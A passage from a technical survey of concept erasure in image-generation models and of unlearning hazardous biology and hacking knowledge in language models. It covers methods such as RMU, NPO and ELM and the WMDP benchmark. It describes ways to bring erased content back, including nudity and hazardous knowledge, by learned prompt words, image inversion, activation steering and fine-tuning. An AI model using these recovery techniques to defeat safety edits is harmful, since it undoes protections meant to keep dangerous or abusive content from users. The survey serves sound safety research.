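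| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned word | Adversarial prompt | Half-made picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
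| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

All seven methods appear to work when tested with ordinary prompts. But when prompted with a learned word, the model edited by Unified Concept Editing produced the erased concept 71 percent of the time. The unedited model produced it 78 percent of the time when prompted with the concept's name, so the edit had removed very little of the ability.

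One could object that the learned word smuggles the concept in, since researchers fit it to pictures of churches, and the study has no model trained without churches for comparison. Still, the same kind of search got 71 percent out of one edited model and 0.6 percent out of another, so the word alone can't be doing all the work. (Gradient ascent may owe some of its resistance to general damage, since its pictures of unrelated things are the worst in the table.)

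### Half-finished pictures, noise and outside steering

The remaining tests use the concept's ordinary name or a picture, with no search for special inputs. In one, Lu and colleagues covered part of a picture of the concept and had the edited model fill the gap. A classifier still recognised the concept in 62 to 69 percent of the completed pictures, compared with 78 percent for the unedited model. These figures are weak evidence either way, because the classifier also saw the part of the picture that was never covered.

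The CLIP score of the filled area alone is more informative. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for Unified Concept Editing, 25.9 for Task Vector and 22.7 for STEREO. Task Vector had largely withstood the learned word, but it could still recognisably redraw missing parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

In another test, the original model begins a picture and the erased model finishes it. The "half-made picture" column gives the results when the original model did only the first five of the 50 denoising steps. When it did ten, the rate at which the erased model completed the concept rose from 3.2 to 21.2 percent for STEREO and from 42.7 to 62.1 percent for Unified Concept Editing. Finishing the picture seems to require some remaining ability, not just following the original model's outline, because gradient ascent and Task Vector started from the same outlines and completed the concept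 in only 3.2 and 6.1 percent of cases.

Adding random noise during generation gives the picture more chances to return to the erased concept. This is the cleanest test of the set because it supplies no information about churches beyond the word "church". Its success rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers ran it several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept. They still point to an obvious weakness, since an erasure that holds only when generation is free of randomness has little value. A standard generation procedure that adds a moderate amount of noise produced part of the effect, bringing back the concept in 13 percent of pictures for ESD-u, 17 percent for Unified Concept Editing and 20 percent for ESD-x.

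In the final version of the study, Lu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise the concept in an unfinished picture, and used it to steer generation. This exposed traces of the concept even in some models that had passed other tests. The objection that the test itself supplies the concept is stronger here, because the classifier adds information about what the concept looks like.

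### What appears in the concept's place

The replacements fit the predictions fairly well. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one consistent alternative, while both versions of Erased Stable Diffusion produced a variety of pictures. Lu and colleagues also compared models at different strengths of erasure. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the pictures moved steadily further from the original concept as the strength increased. With Erased Stable Diffusion, they changed abruptly to pictures like those generated without a prompt, and stronger erasure then changed little.

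The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is weaker than the rest, because avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. Unified Concept Editing, for example, deliberately maps every erased artist to "art".

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The table supports this for Unified Concept Editing and ESD-x. ESD-u is harder to place. A learned word worked on it half as often as on ESD-x, and its CLIP score in the covered-picture test, 23.9, was lower than that of gradient ascent. STEREO resists most searches but can finish a picture that another model has started. The two accounts are probably better seen as ends of a scale. None of the 13 concepts was nudity, so the study doesn't show where the methods fall on that scale for the content that worries developers most.

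### Putting the missing features back

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, from November 2026, does include nudity among its concepts. It uses a sparse autoencoder to test erasures rather than perform them. Shi, Wei and colleagues train the autoencoder on the original model alone, then use it to read the activations of both models. They give each model pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same street, and look for features that distinguish the two prompts in the original model but respond less after erasure. They add the original model's response on about 30 of these features to the erased model's activations while it generates a picture of a new scene, without changing the prompt or the weights. As a control, they do the same with random features.

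The experiment covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 11 were excluded because they had too few usable test cases. The table shows how many of the other 67 met the criterion for recovery, which required the chosen features to beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points.

| Kind of concept | Combinations tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
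| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |
| Artists' styles | 19 | 5 |

The detector found nudity in 48 to 77 percent of pictures, depending on the erasure method, compared with 91 percent for the original model and at most 6 percent with random features.

These totals come from a lenient count. A combination counted as recovered if either of two ways of choosing where to intervene succeeded, and the stricter of the two alone gave 22 out of 67. The researchers had also seen results from the test scenes before settling some details of the procedure. When they fixed the procedure in advance and tried it on new pictures of cats after Unified Concept Editing, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 (15 percent), compared with 76 percent earlier for the same combination and none of 48 with random features. Detectors also count fragments, such as cat fur with no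 cat, as detections. People were better at judging this. In a sample of cat pictures, three raters found both a recognisable cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20, against 1 of 20 for the control.

The more basic difficulty is that the added features come from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Recovery therefore shows that the erased model can still turn those features into a picture, but not that it could generate them itself. Shi and colleagues leave open how much information survived.

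A failed attempt to bring back a style also doesn't show that the style is gone. The sparse features brought back almost nothing of Van Gogh, Monet or the expressionist painter Ernst Ludwig Kirchner, but adding the average difference between the original model's activations with and without the style, across all the activations at once, brought back their brushwork.

Some tests use brief further training, which changes the model's weights rather than only its activations. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested six erasure methods on several types of diffusion model and consistently recovered the erased concepts with high fidelity after minimal retraining. Some of this retraining used a few examples of the concept, which may have taught the model the concept again. Other studies, which Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, found that erased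 concepts can also return after harmless fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence that the concepts were only suppressed, and it is a problem for developers of open-weight models, whose users routinely fine-tune them for ordinary reasons.

### Inputs other than text

Many people use image models to edit photographs or to draw a particular object from a few examples, so an erasure has to withstand more than text prompts. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared text, learned words, and inverted pictures as inputs. Inversion runs the generation process backwards, from an existing picture to noise from which the model can rebuild it. Image editors start from this noise when they change a picture.

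Researchers erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and frogs, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Erased Stable Diffusion, Unified Concept Editing and Receler, which uses adversarial training. The table shows how often an object detector found the erased concept. For the unedited model with ordinary prompts, the rate was 96.1 percent.

| Input | Erased Stable Diffusion | Unified Concept Editing | Receler |
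|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned word, fitted with the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned word, fitted with the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Inverted picture, using the original model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted picture, using the erased model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

(The figures for inverted pictures are for an empty prompt, which generally brought back the most.)

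Learned words work much better for someone who has access to the erased model's weights than for someone who can only work with the public original. Against Receler, learned words made with the original do no better than an ordinary prompt. Receler therefore gives more protection in a closed model than in an open-weight one.

The very high rates for inverted pictures are easy to overinterpret, because the noise already encodes a picture of an airplane and a model may be able to reproduce it while retaining little information about airplanes. A model never trained on pictures of airplanes might also score well, but Weng and colleagues did not test one. A user also gains very little from getting back the picture they put in. The result matters more for editing, where someone could start from a picture of forbidden content and change it.

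The researchers propose a remedy that works during generation. It uses the model's cross-attention to find the area of the picture linked to the forbidden concept and replaces that area with fresh noise. In tests with inverted pictures and the erased model's weights, this reduced the rates to 35.1 percent for Erased Stable Diffusion, 54.4 percent for Unified Concept Editing and 42.2 percent for Receler. However, anyone running an open-weight model can easily leave this step out, just as they can a filter.

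### An erasure leaves a record of its target

An erased model can also reveal what its developer wanted to hide. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues showed that someone with both the original and edited weights can often work out which concepts the developer erased, and how many, within seconds and without generating images.

The toy example of Unified Concept Editing in the previous section helps explain why this is possible. The edit changed the weights from (3, 2) to (1, 2), a difference of (−2, 0). This difference lies along the erased artist's vector, (1, 0), and is perpendicular to the other artist's, (0, 1). In a real model the changes spread over many layers and overlap, but Deng and colleagues found enough of a pattern to match the changes against a list of candidate words.

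They counted a success only if they named every erased concept and no others. For twelve erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with up to 20 objects erased together, they succeeded for every edited model in nearly all settings and for 94 percent of models in the worst setting. Results were similar on Stable Diffusion 3, Flux and the video model CogVideoX. The lowest success rate was 90 percent, on the video model Wan 2.1 with three concepts erased by one of the methods. Adversarial training gave no protection, since they identified every target erased with STEREO or with AdvUnlearn, a 2024 method that also uses adversarial training.

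This does not bring the concept back or show that the model can still draw it, since a perfectly destroyed concept could leave just as clear a trace. The main risk is to privacy, because a developer who erases the faces of people who asked for protection may in effect publish a list of those people. However, the reported accuracy is for everyday objects, and the method can only find names on the candidate list, which would protect private people more than celebrities. The method reveals little about nudity, because developers usually announce that they have erased it.

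### Damage to other concepts

Deng and colleagues also tried to identify erased concepts by comparing pictures from before and after the edit. When Erased Stable Diffusion was used to remove a single concept, that concept changed the most in 82 percent of models. With five targets, the five most changed concepts included only 16 percent of the targets. Erasure alters so many other concepts that it is hard to tell from the pictures alone which ones the developer meant to erase.

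Lu and colleagues also measured how much each method damaged unrelated concepts. After Unified Concept Editing, a classifier recognised 75 percent of pictures of them, close to the 78 percent that the unedited model scored on the concepts in the study. After gradient ascent and STEREO, it recognised only 52 or 53 percent. The methods that best resisted a learned word also did the most damage, which fits the idea that they work by destruction. This pattern comes from only seven methods, so it can't show that the damage is unavoidable.

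What counts as damage is partly a choice. Lu and colleagues ask whether a developer who erases Van Gogh from a model should also want to lose Edvard Munch, and whether the answer should be the same in reverse. They add that current methods can't offer that much control.

An erasure method can also damage permitted concepts while missing parts of the forbidden one. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) arranged objects in a hierarchy of broader and narrower categories and tested related prompts as well as the erased name. Erased models could still produce the target from prompts that used a narrower category or a more detailed description, so a model with "vehicle" erased may still respond to "truck". Attributes of the erased object could also appear in other parts of the picture. Developers therefore can't assume that erasing a general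 term removes everything under it, and erasing a longer list of specific terms damages more permitted concepts.

### What adversarial training gains and costs

To prevent these recoveries, adversarial methods such as AdvUnlearn, Receler and STEREO search for inputs that bring the erased concept back and train the model to withstand them.

This works well against the kind of input used in training. In Weng and colleagues' tests, adversarial prompts raised the detection rate for Erased Stable Diffusion from 26.5 to 66.7 percent but left Receler at about 15 percent. In Lu and colleagues' tests, learned words succeeded 6.3 percent of the time against STEREO, compared with 31.8 percent against ESD-u. The method protects only partly against other kinds of attack. Receler failed in more than half of cases against words learned with its own weights, and almost always against inverted pictures.

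More robust erasure can do more damage to images of unrelated concepts. STEREO's pictures of these were recognisable 52.8 percent of the time, almost 18 points less often than ESD-u's. The more robust methods may also erase fewer concepts. When Deng and colleagues reproduced the methods with their official code, they found that each could erase only a limited number of concepts before the erasure weakened or the model's general abilities declined. In tests with sets of one, three, five, ten and 20 objects, the limit was 20 for Unified Concept Editing, three for STEREO and one for AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn could therefore suit a developer who wants to erase a single category such as nudity, but not one who wants to erase a long list of artists.

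*CGCE* (Nguyen and Patel, 2025) describes the same trade-off between robust erasure and the quality of safe, unrelated images, and proposes guiding generation with a classifier instead. Gradient ascent did as much damage as STEREO without adversarial training, so the damage may come from making a concept hard to recover, whatever the method. RECE, which like STEREO searches for inputs that regenerate the concept, kept 71.7 percent accuracy on unrelated concepts. Against RECE, adversarial prompts brought the erased concept back 7.2 percent of the time, but a learned word did so 58.2 percent of the time.

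### Old models and new ones

Most of these numbers, including Lu and colleagues' published figures and all of Weng and colleagues', come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small model from 2022. Newer models need different erasure methods, so their percentages may be higher or lower.

There is less evidence from newer models. In one small trial on Flux, Shi and colleagues tried to restore the English springer spaniel after it had been erased. The detector found the dog in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen features and 8 of 48 with random ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Identifying erased concepts does work on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, but it does not show whether those models can still generate them.

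## Unlearning biological, chemical and hacking knowledge in language models

Checking whether a language model still holds dangerous knowledge about viruses is harder than checking whether an edited image model still draws churches. A classifier can check the images, but testing the language model requires questions about material that nobody wants to publish. Until 2024, AI companies and government institutes kept most such tests private, so researchers working on unlearning had no common benchmark. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They also introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

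WMDP and RMU are both still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests a new method on WMDP and compares it with RMU. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) uses WMDP with Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023 that Li and colleagues also used.

### Questions that stop short of the dangerous part

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, developed WMDP with Scale AI and more than a dozen universities, at a cost of over $200,000. Specialists in each field first listed the steps an attacker would have to take. These range from choosing an agent to building, testing and releasing it for a biological attack, and from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in for a cyberattack. The specialists then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know to carry out these steps. They concentrated on offensive knowledge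 because losing defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety rules, would make a model worse for legitimate users.

The questions in the WMDP benchmark cover topics close to the hazardous knowledge, so that publishing them doesn't provide a manual. In biology, many questions cover precursors. For example, published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible comes before the development of new ones, so a model that lost its knowledge of that research would probably also lose much of what it knows about developing new pathogens. In chemistry, a topic such as synthesis ranges from harmless to very sensitive, and the questions stay near the boundary of what is sensitive. In computer security, the questions cover components of a cyberweapon, mainly those with few peaceful uses.

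At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the group dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped to check the set against US export controls. The published version has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. (The Center for AI Safety counted 4,157 in its announcement of the first release.)

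Li and colleagues withdrew 122 sensitive questions from the biology set and used them as a private test. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy for the sensitive ones, although the check covers only one model and one field.

A low WMDP score is meant to be more informative than a high one. According to Li and colleagues, a model that fails the questions probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that answers them well may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

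### How RMU works

RMU does not train on the questions. For biology, its forget set is a collection of research papers, including those the experts used to write the questions. For computer security, it is text that Li and colleagues collected by keyword from the code-sharing site GitHub and then had a language model screen for detailed offensive content. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

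The method acts on the model's activations. The developer picks one fairly early layer and a random direction $u$, which is a list of numbers with a total length of 1. When the model reads hazardous text, training pushes that layer's activations towards the fixed point $c \cdot u$, where $c$ sets how far away the point lies. When the model reads ordinary text, training holds the activations where they were:

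$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \text{average over hazardous tokens of } \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \text{average over ordinary tokens of } \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2$$

$M_{\text{old}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ are the layer's activations for token $t$ in the original model and the model being trained. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ controls how strongly training preserves the original activations on ordinary text.

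Suppose the layer computes only two numbers per token. If $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 10, the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with activations (1, 2) then has a squared error of 5² + 6² = 61, and training reduces this by moving the activations towards the target. An ordinary token whose activations were also (1, 2) before training adds nothing to the loss if they stay there. If they drift to (1, 3), the squared error is 1, which is multiplied by $\alpha$. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so even this small drift adds 1,200 to the loss.

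In this example, the target is more than four times as long as the original activations. The length seems to matter more than the direction. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered activations towards a direction associated with a novice's answers. Li and colleagues found that a random direction worked just as well if it made the activations equally large. They attribute this to later layers having trouble processing such large values.

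RMU changes only three layers during training, so it takes little compute, but this also makes it unclear how much knowledge it removes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may obscure knowledge more than unlearn it, and they found that fine-tuning the model on the computer security texts restored its scores.

### The original scores

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models of the time, and each cell of the table shows the score before and after RMU. MMLU is a large set of exam questions in many academic subjects. Guessing gives 25 percent on both MMLU and WMDP. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores a model's conversation from 1 to 10.

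| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Scores on hazardous questions fell close to chance, while general knowledge scores dropped by one or two points. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. Of the three, SCRUB reduced the biology score the most, but only to 43.8 percent, and it cut the MT-Bench score to 1.43.

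But scores in some MMLU subjects fell far more than the average. Yi-34B's score in virology fell from 57.2 to 22.3 percent, which is no better than guessing, and its score in computer security fell from 84 to 46 percent. College biology lost only about five points and college computer science six. The collateral damage is concentrated in the subjects closest to the forget set, and the average barely changes because these subjects are a small part of MMLU.

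The choice of retain set probably contributed to the loss of introductory virology, because training on Wikipedia articles on assorted subjects does not specifically preserve that knowledge. Li and colleagues had prepared a retain set of general biology papers, but RMU worked better when the retained text was very different from the hazardous text, because the model could relearn the hazardous material from similar text.

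The WMDP researchers measured chemical knowledge but did not try to unlearn it, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8 percent on chemistry both before and after unlearning with RMU. For biology and hacking, the researchers suggest that companies could give the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted users such as virologists and security professionals. A company can do this only if it keeps control of the weights.

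### Why gradient ascent wrecks a model

Many other methods work on the model's output instead of its activations. The simplest is gradient ascent, which here makes the next token in a hazardous text less probable. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, the program minimises the average of

$$\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

over the forget set.

However, the logarithm of the probability has no lowest value. It is about −0.7 when the probability is 0.5, −4.6 when it is 0.01 and −9.2 when it is 0.0001, so training can always improve the score by lowering the probability further. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that in a simple classifier, the updates for an example the model has already unlearned stay about the same size, and the weights keep moving away from their starting point at a steady rate.

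Zhang and colleagues call the result of gradient ascent "catastrophic collapse". They observed it on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all 200, then try to make it unlearn some of them. Because the authors are fictional, the model can't have learned the facts elsewhere. Training a second model without the chosen authors, for comparison, takes little compute. Under gradient ascent, the first model briefly became more like the comparison model, but then its general abilities dropped to zero and it produced gibberish. Stopping early can help, but Zhang and colleagues found no reliable way to tell when to stop.

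The same weakness may explain LLMU's result on WMDP. LLMU, one of the three older methods that Li and colleagues tested, combines gradient ascent with other training terms. It left Zephyr-7B's biology score at 59.5 percent but reduced its MMLU score to 44.7 percent and its MT-Bench score to 1.00, the lowest possible.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed a repair, negative preference optimization (NPO). It adapts a common way of training chatbots, direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the developer supplies pairs of answers and the model learns to favour the better one. NPO treats every text in the forget set as a worse answer and supplies no better one. It minimises the average of

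$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ comes from the original model and $\beta$ is a setting. This expression cannot fall below zero. Its adjustments point the same way as those of gradient ascent, but each is multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_{\text{new}}^{\beta}}{\pi_{\text{new}}^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{old}}^{\beta}}$$

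Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the original model gives a text a probability of 0.5. The two models are identical at the start, so the weight is 1 and NPO behaves just like gradient ascent. The weight falls to 0.18 when the text's probability reaches 0.05, and to 0.02 when it reaches 0.005. Texts that the model has already unlearned therefore have little influence on further training. In the simple case that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the distance of the model's parameters from their starting point grows only logarithmically with training time, so each doubling of the training time adds a roughly constant amount to that distance.

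NPO combined with a retain term was the only method that came close to the comparison model when unlearning 10 percent of the TOFU authors while mostly preserving general abilities. With retuned settings, it could unlearn 50 and even 90 percent. The retain term also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model responds roughly as if it had never seen those authors.

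Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, pointed out that NPO has a flaw too, because it measures progress only by distance from the original model. The weight starts at 1 for every text, however well the original model had learned it, so some of the training goes to texts that were already nearly forgotten. NPO also did worse on short answers than on long ones. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and divides the log-probability by the length of the text. The table shows their results for unlearning 5 percent of the TOFU authors. Forget quality is based on a statistical test of whether the unlearned model can be told apart from the comparison model, and values above 0.05 count as a success.

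| Model | Forget quality | General abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Retrained without the authors | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.00001 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Invented authors are an easy case for unlearning because nothing else in the model depends on them. On a test using BBC news articles, SimNPO lowered the model's knowledge score on the articles it was meant to forget from 62.9 to 44.8, while a model retrained without them scored 33.3. SimNPO also lowered the score on articles the model was meant to keep, from 54.3 to 39.7. NPO did worse on both measures. Hazardous biology is presumably more like the news articles than the invented authors, since it shares facts and vocabulary with many other subjects.

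### Answering like a novice

Gradient ascent and NPO specify what a model should stop producing, and RMU specifies a meaningless internal state, but none of them specifies what the model should write instead. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) aimed for a model that stays coherent when a forbidden subject comes up. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the same reasoning as Erased Stable Diffusion, which two of them had helped develop.

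ELM uses the original model to work out what a less knowledgeable model would write. For each hazardous text, the program computes the probabilities of the next token three times: with no introduction, with one that presents the writer as an expert in bioweapons, and with one that presents the writer as a novice. It combines them into a target:

$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t) \propto P(x_t)\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid \text{novice})}{P(x_t \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

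Suppose only two tokens are possible, a technical term and a vague word, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. The expert introduction changes the probabilities to 0.8 for the technical term and 0.2 for the vague word, and the novice introduction reverses them. With $\eta = 1$, the technical term gets 0.5 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.125 and the vague word gets 0.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 2. Rescaling these values to add up to 1 gives the technical term a probability of about 0.06. This is well below the 0.2 it has with the novice introduction, so ELM does more than imitate a novice. It steers away from the expert, much as Erased Stable Diffusion steers away from a forbidden image.

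Training moves the model towards this target on hazardous text and towards its original predictions on other text. For small models, a third loss term trains the model on passages generated from the target probabilities. Without this term, Zephyr-7B wrote gibberish about the erased subjects, but larger models did not need it.

Gandikota and colleagues compared ELM with RMU on several models. They measured the fluency of responses to hazardous prompts by using a second model to calculate how unlikely the text was. The "surprise" column shows the results, with lower values for more fluent text.

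| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |

On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU erase about equally well, but ELM's text is much more fluent. On Llama-3 8B Instruct, ELM erases more and damages general knowledge less, but RMU has the better fluency score. Repetitive text can also score well on this measure because it is easy to predict. ELM also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, reducing the biology score from 82.4 to 33.7 percent.

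A model edited with ELM can write fluent text that makes little sense. When Gandikota and colleagues asked one how the genomes of two virus families affect vaccine development, it suggested that alphaviruses might be "alpha dominant" and then called the subject too dangerous to pursue. The reply could pass for a novice's, but it is useless as an answer to a legitimate question about vaccines. The researchers acknowledge that ELM weakens the model on subjects close to the erased one.

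### Twelve methods on one model

By 2025 there were dozens of variants, mostly with results on different models and tests. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, ran twelve of them on Llama-3 8B Instruct, using the biology part of WMDP. They sorted the methods into three families:

- **Divergence** methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. NPO and SimNPO are examples.
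- **Representation** methods disrupt the activations, as RMU does.
- **Rejection** methods train the model to give a particular kind of reply, usually a form of "I don't know". One applies DPO, with a refusal as the better answer. Fan and colleagues also put ELM here, which is debatable because its target is a novice's text and not a refusal.

Their main criticism is about how researchers score unlearned models. The usual WMDP test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and counts the most probable letter as its answer, even if the model would have written something else.

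For one WMDP question about the risk of obtaining virions (complete virus particles), the correct answer is B, "Re-creating dangerous pathogens". Both NPO and RMU changed the model's choice to D, so both count as having unlearned the answer under the usual test. When Fan and colleagues let the models write a reply, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string of characters, and the RMU model produced a grammatical but irrelevant phrase.

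The probabilities assigned to the four answer letters help explain the difference. After NPO, all four were close to zero and nearly equal, and the model gave much higher probabilities to meaningless tokens. RMU left the four probabilities in their normal range but changed their order. The standard test gives similar results for a model that can no longer answer and one that picks the wrong answer.

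Fan and colleagues therefore added tests of written answers. To test hazardous knowledge, they used a separate program to check whether the model's reply implied the correct answer. To test general abilities, they used IFEval, which measures whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

NPO and RMU had almost the same WMDP scores, 28 and 27 percent. Their average scores on three multiple-choice tests of general abilities were also similar. But NPO did much worse on the instructions and mathematics problems, which suggests that it had damaged the model's writing well beyond biology. Some of this damage also showed up in multiple choice, since on MMLU alone the NPO model scored 46 percent and the RMU model 60.

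Rejection methods, by contrast, looked better on written answers than on multiple choice, probably because a model can learn to write "I don't know" while still giving the highest probability to the correct letter. DPO did considerably better when the researchers judged its written answers, and it followed instructions and solved mathematics problems about as well as the original model. But refusing to answer while still favoring the correct letter is closer to suppressing knowledge than to unlearning it.

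Fan and colleagues averaged the results of both kinds of test and ranked representation methods first, rejection methods second and divergence methods last. The best methods in these families were RMU, DPO and SimNPO, respectively. The ranking gives equal weight to leftover knowledge and damage to general abilities, so a developer who cared more about one might choose differently. Divergence methods, for example, generally scored best at erasing knowledge.

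The written test is only partly open-ended, because the prompt still lists the four answer options and gives two examples of the expected format. It therefore doesn't show whether a model could explain a procedure in its own words. Gibberish also counts as successful forgetting, because it never implies the correct answer.

The study also shows how much RMU's results depend on its settings. Fan and colleagues used RMU to lower the model's score on the biology questions to 27 percent, with an MMLU score of 60. Gandikota and colleagues, using the same method on the same model, reported 46.2 percent and an MMLU score of 56.5. Comparisons are therefore weak evidence that a new method is better when its inventors tune both it and its rivals.

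### What the questions measure

WMDP itself causes some difficulties, because its questions only partly match the forget sets supplied with them. *SHRED* (2026) searched those texts for the longer words of each correct answer. It found at least one for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the computer security questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A method could therefore remove everything the supplied texts teach and still leave the model able to answer many questions. Part of this gap is intended, because Li and colleagues wanted methods that generalise from a sample to a whole field, but it still makes a disappointing score hard to interpret.

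Other questions may not be dangerous enough. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled questions on computer security did not test dangerous knowledge. A perfectly precise method would leave those answers intact. For Gemma 2 9B, which scored 58 percent before unlearning, the best result to aim for would then be about 30 percent:

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

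If the model originally knew all 20 harmless answers, the figure would be 37 percent. A method that reaches 25 percent has therefore probably suppressed some harmless knowledge too.

For Zephyr-7B, which started at 44 percent, the same calculation gives 28 percent. RMU achieved almost exactly that score in 2024, but the model's MMLU score in computer security also fell from 65 to 45 percent. WMDP alone can't reveal this damage, so by that measure the erasure looks perfectly precise.

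A low score on WMDP does not establish that a model has lost the knowledge being tested. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed methods based mainly on gradient training and found none that made a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They conclude that WMDP and similar benchmarks detect suppression well but cannot certify removal. In an experiment reported in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), redirecting activations while the model was running lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the computer security questions from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, with a loss of less than one point on MMLU. The weights did not change, so switching the redirection off restores the original model.

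## Tests of whether unlearned knowledge is gone

An unlearned model that scores 27 percent on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but no longer use it to choose answers. Early tests pointed to the second explanation. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) examined LLMU and a newer method, RMU, which disrupts a model's activations when it reads hazardous text. Rewording the questions or putting five solved examples before them could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Further training on unrelated data almost completely restored the scores from before unlearning.

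Relearning is harder to interpret when the new training data covers the forbidden subject, because the model may be learning the material from that data. A method could also look successful because it slows further training, even if it hasn't removed any knowledge.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949, and suppose that a developer in each world trains a model and then makes it unlearn the date. If the unlearning removes the date completely, nobody can tell from the weights which world a model came from. In symbols,

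$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

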